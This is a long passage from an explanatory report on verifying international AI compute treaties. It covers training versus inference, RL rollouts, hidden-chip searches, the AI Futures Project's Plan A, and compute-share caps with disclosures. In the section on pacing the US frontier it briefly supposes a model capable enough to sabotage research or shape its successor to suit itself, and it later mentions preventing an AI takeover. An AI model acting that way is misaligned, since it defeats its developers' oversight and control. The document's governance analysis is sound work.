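None of the runs used RL, so the experiment can't show directly whether the method would recognise it. RL's weight updates are a form of training, so the monitor would probably flag them if they ran on a monitored chip. Rollouts are ordinary token generation, so a chip that only generated rollouts would probably look as if it were serving customers. If a treaty allowed some RL, the operator would declare it and the inspectors would add it to their recordings, after which the monitor would presumably accept any amount of it. Inspectors would still need another way to count the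 compute used in order to enforce a limit such as 10²³ FLOP.

### Why totals may not be enough

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, combines many of these methods in one design. Cankaya also questions what most earlier drafts set out to measure, expecting that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the fraction of a data centre's computation spent on training, would not be enough to stop secret development or deployment.

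Cankaya thinks states might want to require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, register every system during and after training, and get approval before using a system, even inside the company. States might also prohibit particular uses, such as secret influence campaigns. An operator could report its total training compute correctly and still break all of these rules, so Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, meaning every run of data through a model.

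A record of every forward pass is far more than inspectors would need to check the FLOP limits in MIRI's 2025 draft, but they could use it to add up the computation in a training run. The same record would help them enforce MIRI's restrictions on AI research, which might otherwise be impossible to check when coding agents do the work.

In the proposed system, network taps would commit to the traffic and inspectors would select records at random. The operator would feed the original data into a sealed group of computers in its own building. The operator, the inspectors and a third party would each supply some of these computers, from different manufacturers. Each set would repeat the computation, test it against the rules, and release a result only if the other sets agreed. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

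Cankaya disagrees with Harack and colleagues about how far verification should rely on security features built into chips. Harack and colleagues see confidential computing as a fairly quick way to start because some leading chips already have it. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust any commercial chip to protect them from each other, and notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. If Cankaya is right, verification depends much more on network taps, which nobody has yet tested at full scale.

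A random hardware fault or a bug in the inspectors' software could also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch would not always mean cheating. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but that an operator who could blame every mismatch on a fault could cheat with little risk. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

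This design comes closest of all these to separating RL from ordinary inference. Inspectors could repeat the rollouts and updates on their computers and see which text was used in training. The design would be harder to install for RL than for inference. A monitored group of inference chips can be as small as a few hundred, since little besides text has to cross its boundary. For training, inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one monitored unit or tap internal links that carry far more data. Cankaya also asks readers how large a secret training run would have to be to defeat a slowdown, and adds "What about inference and RL?", but the paper doesn't answer that question.

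### Whether the line between training and inference will last

Two 2026 surveys by Ansari each rate the readiness of 20 mechanisms. The April survey covers hardware and mostly treats training as something inspectors can identify and measure. It cites classifiers that used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result came from cooperative conditions, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on an operator trying to mislead them.

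Ansari also considers meters built into chips. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated enough for such controls to work much beyond that. Harack's group is more optimistic about timing, largely because its methods use existing chip features or equipment that operators can add to existing data centres. A meter would count rollouts and customers' answers in the same way, so a treaty would still need another method to tell them apart.

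The September survey, *Beyond Training*, argues that the boundary is no longer a reliable guide to what AI can do. Models gain abilities from longer reasoning, and when developers connect them to tools and memory so that they can work as agents. Developers can also compress capable models to run on consumer hardware, which rules for large data centres would not cover. The survey proposes keeping training thresholds as a first filter for models that need attention, with separate rules for what happens after release.

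The boundary between training and inference is still technically clear, even though an RL run needs both kinds of operations. But the early treaty drafts assumed that training operations determine how dangerous a model is, and that assumption has weakened.

Rules for inference are not ready to replace rules for training, at least between rival states. *Beyond Training* calls 15 of its 20 mechanisms "currently deployable" because they use technology that a major company already has in service, but the label means only that the basic technology exists. The survey rates none of the 20 as adequate against a powerful state that runs the models itself. It also finds that further fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. A treaty that relied on models to refuse prohibited work would therefore need to control post-training too.

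### Finding the chips first

All of these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. They compare how eight proposals handle each problem.

Four of the eight documents set thresholds: MIRI's agreement, *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's essay and the "pause button" paper. The other four, including the reports by Baker's and Harack's groups, study verification and don't set thresholds. Only MIRI's draft prohibits post-training above a specific amount of compute, 10²³ FLOP, though *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay cover post-training in other ways.

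The proposals focus mostly on chips that inspectors can already see. Koopmanschap and Barten list eight methods for finding hidden facilities, from satellite images to whistleblowers, and the proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include none of them. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten argue that searches for hidden facilities will be the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds drop. When a prohibited run needs fewer chips, searches stop working because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Inspectors can still monitor known chips one by one and, in the worst case, switch off a whole facility. They can also still follow new chips from the factory, because very few companies make them.

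Satellite images are better at revealing large data centres than small ones. One classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, and missed every one below that. A site of this size needs unusually large cooling equipment, while one with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. Electricity records have a similar weakness because there are many more small sites to check. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

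Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if someone were hiding it.

The facility size at which searches become unreliable matters far more for some treaties than for others. The table shows how long facilities of three sizes, running at full speed, would take to reach the limits in different drafts.

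| Facility | 10²³ FLOP (MIRI, post-training) | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI, any training) | 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 320 years |

A facility that satellites are likely to miss would take decades to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but 100 chips in a container could exceed MIRI's post-training limit in under two weeks. MIRI's draft therefore depends much more than the others on states declaring their chips honestly when the treaty begins and on good tracking afterwards. If the tracking works, inspectors need to search only for chips that were hidden then, and those become less useful as they age.

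The figure of 10,000 H100s is uncertain because it comes from a single study that used public information. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They leave out consumer graphics cards and don't consider whether governments would accept the necessary inspections. They think progress may be easier on the other two problems, so they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on searching. They also suggest studying restrictions on research, because slower progress in algorithms would give governments more time before they had to lower the thresholds.

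## 2026: proposals that govern how computing power is divided

The treaty drafts of 2023 to 2025 mostly limited the size of a training run or the speed of a group of chips. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published several proposals that limit how much computing power companies put into AI research. A company's rollouts and coding agents would count towards such a limit because they are used for AI research, so no one would have to classify them as training or inference.

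The longest of these documents is *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI Futures Project calls the scenario's policies Plan A and offers them as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to its announcement, developers in the scenario would have built superintelligence in 2030 without the agreement, but instead wait until 2040.

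### The pause and what may run during it

Plan A begins with a halt of about six months in 2029, during which nobody carries out large-scale AI research and development (R&D). A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, describes such a halt as a ban on "compute-intensive AI R&D" and compares it to MIRI's proposal. The halt allows no new training runs. Governments could enforce it through declarations of computing power and physical inspections, without seeing anyone's algorithms.

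The ban covers pretraining, RL and experiments, so a developer gains nothing by relabelling one as another. But the supplement gives no numerical threshold for "large-scale". The hospital's fine-tuning run of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP is presumably too small to count, while it is unclear whether an RL run of 10²³ FLOP would.

*AI 2040* would let inference continue during the pause. Consumers would keep their access to frontier models throughout, and companies could still use existing systems for products and safety work, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a blog post on the scenario. It is less clear whether a company could use its own coding agents to write software for its next model. That work is AI research by any ordinary meaning, but running a few agents is hardly compute-intensive.

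A pause of this kind depends on inspectors being able to tell inference from training. Lui (2026) points out in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* that Plan A puts inference-only verification first and leaves verified training until later, and warns against relying mostly on inference-only verification. Checking that a training run stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

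Neither method is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let operators turn them back on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, expects the technology to take one or two years. If so, a pause in 2029 could leave customers' services running, but one in early 2027 would probably interrupt them.

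### Two kinds of data centre

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* treats the halt as a crude stopgap, to be replaced later by more mature rules. By then, according to Alexander, the two countries would control the supply of new chips and would have moved nearly all existing ones to licensed sites that each side can audit. Companies would train new models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use models of that level to work on AI safety.

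A capability ceiling applies equally whether a developer reaches it through pretraining or RL. Like Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, it depends on tests whose results vary with the amount of inference compute allowed.

The transparency plan divides the licensed sites into two types. Inference data centres run only models on an approved list. R&D data centres allow training and experiments, "everything needed to produce a new set of model weights". Fine-tuning produces new weights, so it belongs at an R&D data centre however little computation it takes. The hospital could still adapt a model to read scans, since anyone may buy computing time at an R&D site. The hospital's code would be public, but the scans could presumably go into a closed database that also holds the model weights.

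The plan then sorts inference by what people use it for.

| Risk | Examples | Where the model runs | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | AI research | R&D data centre, on chips that inspectors have verified as inference-only | Prompts and written reasoning go into a database that outsiders can query |
| High | Building robots, chips or chip-making equipment, research relevant to engineered pandemics | Inference data centre | The operator must log what the model does |
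| Lower | Chatbots, medicine, law | Inference data centre | The operator need not keep any, if the model is behind the frontier |

MIRI's draft had no such rule. Under Plan A, a company could not run its research agents in an ordinary data centre and describe them as ordinary users. The separation also limits the damage if someone breaks the rule, because an agent at an inference site could write training software but would have no direct access to research chips to test it on.

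Rollouts matter less under this arrangement because an R&D site generates them and trains on them under the same monitoring. Text can still reach R&D sites from the other type of site, because guards would physically carry all high-risk records and some lower-risk ones there for safety researchers to study. If a developer trained on these records, the answers given to customers would in effect become rollouts. The R&D site's logs should reveal such training, but Plan A would need a rule on whether to allow it.

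The authors call their preferred arrangement total research transparency. Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments would be public, while the parameters would stay inside. To keep anyone from smuggling parameters out, an R&D site could send out only about one megabyte of data a second. Alexander writes that stealing a model over the network would take decades. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would take

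10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds,

or less than twelve days, if a thief could use the whole connection. The claim therefore relies on the other safeguards. Users would bid for the bandwidth, and a public database would keep a copy of everything they sent. A thief who could hide stolen data in a thousandth of the traffic would need 32 years.

### Hidden chips and published algorithms

Alexander says Plan A resumes training, despite fears of superintelligence, because agreements end. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a trustless agreement becomes impossible once somebody can train a dangerous model on university equipment. Plan A is intended to teach the world something useful about AI safety before then.

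The group also worries about chips that governments fail to find. It estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the world's total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so the untraced 1.5% would be equivalent to 300,000 H100s. At full speed, these could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 39 days. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of chips that investigators might not trace at around a million.

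According to Alexander, the group nevertheless calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain quite uncertain. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the hidden researchers' algorithms improve, and leaks under Plan A would help improve them. The team's rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, compared with 47% if governments published only filtered reports and 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities. The team accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than hidden projects, and it relies on slowing algorithmic research so that there is less to leak.

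In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader doubted that this would be enough. The reader thought researchers who can publish freely will probably find a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such work. Someone replied that this was overstated, since Plan A contains significant measures to slow algorithmic progress. A team member replied that they were open to stricter rules but feared that limits on speech would leave the public less able to judge AI risks. Someone else asked how a deal could survive if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm and each could run it in secret. The first reader had no solution and thought even this situation would very probably end in extinction.

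Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, studied whether limits on computing power also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips for their experiments, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow it dramatically. This gives some support to the reader's worry, although the same worry applies to any draft that limits only computing power. Another participant suggested restricting the supply of chips instead of building many more data centres, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself. The team also told the first reader that a full halt, which the scenario includes as Plan S, was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

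### Disputes and surveillance

In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which lets a model learn new skills on the job from small amounts of data. The method would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety checks that assume a model stays the same after release. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding whether such a method is prohibited.

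Continual learning is a problem for all the drafts because it removes the line between training and inference. By MIRI's definition, a model that adjusts its parameters while answering customers is training every time someone uses it. Under Plan A, after its first update it would no longer match the version on the approved list, so it could not run at an inference data centre unless the two governments changed the rules. Each government would face pressure to do so from domestic companies that stood to gain. If they meant to keep the agreement for ten years, they would need to decide beforehand who settles such questions.

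Critics also fear surveillance, since operators would log much of what people do with AI. In a reply to the same critique, someone who appears to be an *AI 2040* author argued that most alternatives would be worse because they would leave power over AI with fewer companies and less public oversight, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well if operators left a much larger share of inference unlogged. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. Prices per unit of computation already fall by 30% a year, which would offset a 3% increase in about a month. This answers an objection about cost but offers little reassurance to people who dislike the logging.

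According to the paper, leading AI companies and large parts of the American executive branch, which have more power than the paper's online critics, would probably resist total transparency because it would hand their algorithms to competitors and rival governments.

### Starting with one country

Plan A puts the international agreement before serious domestic regulation. Within weeks the group was considering the opposite order. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded in August with four options for the United States alone:

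- A temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes.
- A delay before companies may use a new model for AI research, perhaps nine months after its training ends.
- A limit on risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

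The first option restricts internal inference more than MIRI's draft does. If customers get 100% of the computing power, a company cannot run even one coding agent for itself or test a model for safety. Lifland and colleagues see this option as a stopgap.

The minimum shares would leave a company 5% to use as it liked. Auditors would not have to judge whether the 25% was spent on safety, because the company would have to publish everything it did with that share, and few companies would give away a valuable improvement. The government would also measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

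The nine-month delay applies directly to inference by restricting which model a company's research agents may use, but it doesn't limit how many agents the company runs. It would slow progress and postpone the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. Lifland and colleagues recommend either the delay or the minimum shares.

They consider the limit on risk the best option if governments could carry it out well, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even very inefficient ones. Their example is an existential risk below 1% a month. A company that stayed just under that limit would create a risk of about 11% over a year. The risk estimates would be subjective, and the authors admit that this makes the option vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

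They call the same measures, with some differences, promising for international use, and want domestic rules to become international as early as possible. They also argue that American rules would slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. Kokotajlo made a similar case in a July interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He now favoured the United States adopting rules first and then inviting China to match them, and gave the example of budgeting 80% of computing power for customers and 20% for research.

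### Disclosing where the computing power goes

Enforcing any of these shares requires knowing what a company's chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report this regularly and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs such a system, including limits that don't mention computing power. For instance, a company could evade the nine-month delay by running its newest model on unmonitored chips.

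A week later, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed the idea in more detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log the user, chip type, hours and model for every job on its chips. It would convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs by purpose using a mixture of AI and human judgement, and publish each purpose's share of the total. The paper includes an example of what a company would disclose before and after shifting computing power away from research that makes AI more capable.

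| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Answers to customers that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other answers to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. The 1% in the second row is that 20% minus the 19% for research. The three uses that gain computing power each grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the company in the example divides the freed computing power among them in proportion to what each already had.

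Internal inference includes evaluations, coding agents and RL rollouts, all of which count as capabilities work when they support it. MIRI's Article II left open whether rollouts count towards an RL run. They do count here, including those the developer discards, because they occupied the chips.

Generation's share of compute also depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or chip-hours. In the customer-service experiment, generation took 89% of the FLOP. Chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training, so generation takes a larger share of their time. If the chips ran at 10% of peak speed during generation and 40% during updates, generation would account for 97% of the chip-hours.

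Answers to customers are not limited unless they later contribute to a more capable model. If the company trains on them, or paraphrases them and trains on the result, they count toward the capabilities share. This rule covers distillation from a company's own products, but would not cover another company that trained on the same answers. It also doesn't account for what customers do, so an outside AI laboratory that rented coding agents to improve its own models would appear in the disclosure as an ordinary customer. Plan A's top risk tier would cover that laboratory, but this would require examining how customers use the models.

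Larsen and Dean concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. They count anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, and argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter as long as companies can't use the exempt research to gain much capability. A government would still have to draw the boundary, and much of the research on making models follow instructions would be close to it.

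### How long a cap would delay progress

Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, though they call the estimate rough. They use the term "intelligence explosion" to mean a period when AI systems improve their successors at a rapidly increasing pace.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the example company goes from 66% to 15%. Its research then has 4.4 times less computing power than before, and the delay is the time that ordinary growth takes to make up the difference:

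delay in years = ln(66 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(growth factor per year).

Epoch AI reports on its *Our latest work* page (2026) that the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Its capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6, because newer chips and software run agents more efficiently. The delay is 1.6 years using the first figure and just under one year using the second. The calculation leaves out human researchers and better algorithms, which the cap would not directly reduce.

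It also shows that a cap on shares works differently from a cap on FLOP. The company loses time once, when the cap starts. After that, its research can grow as fast as its total stock of chips, and it may have more money to buy chips because more computing power is available for paying customers. A fixed limit such as MIRI's would stay the same however many chips a company bought.

The amounts of computing power involved also differ greatly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or two to three million H100-equivalents. A 15% share of two million is 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform more than 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at full speed, whereas MIRI's limit for a single training run is 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing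 power, so disclosures by those companies would not cover most of it.

Larsen and Dean agree that a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable, either Plan A or Plan S. For Plan S, they link to a one-page summary of MIRI's agreement.

A treaty between rivals would also need stronger checks than the basic audit proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that this audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think auditors could hold the error to about 6% with additional measures.

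If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. The unreported part might also be the most valuable.

The same group's 2025 *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent research assistants on 6% of its computing power. Even the 7% that the example company reports as idle would be worth checking, because at a company with two million H100s it would amount to 140,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two hours.

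### Whether inference already speeds up AI research

MIRI left inference unrestricted partly because it was not obvious in August 2025 that existing models could do much to advance the development of superintelligence. The 2026 proposals assume that models already can, or soon will.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the theoretical case that the first systems able to automate AI development fully might produce dramatically better ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. It considers two obstacles, the computing power needed for experiments and the months each training run takes, and finds plausible ways around both. If that is right, a treaty that stopped new chips but did not restrict internal inference could fail quickly.

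*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, is more cautious. There is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but it is much less clear how far this will speed up gains in capabilities. IFP therefore proposes that analysts specify in advance which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources to inference and new applications, or to safety.

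If models already do a growing part of AI research, MIRI's reason for not restricting their inference is weaker than it was in 2025. IFP's assessment doesn't establish whether the contribution is "substantial", the threshold in MIRI's condition. A treaty signed now would do better to cover research agents from the start, because AI companies would probably notice the speed-up in research before any inspector did.

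### Talks between the United States and China

Fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda before the September 2026 meeting of presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The think tank's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) gives its experts' assessments of new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

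If the two governments ever negotiate a limit on training, they will need to define training. They could use the definitions in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as a starting point, though both laws use them only to assign reporting and risk-management duties.
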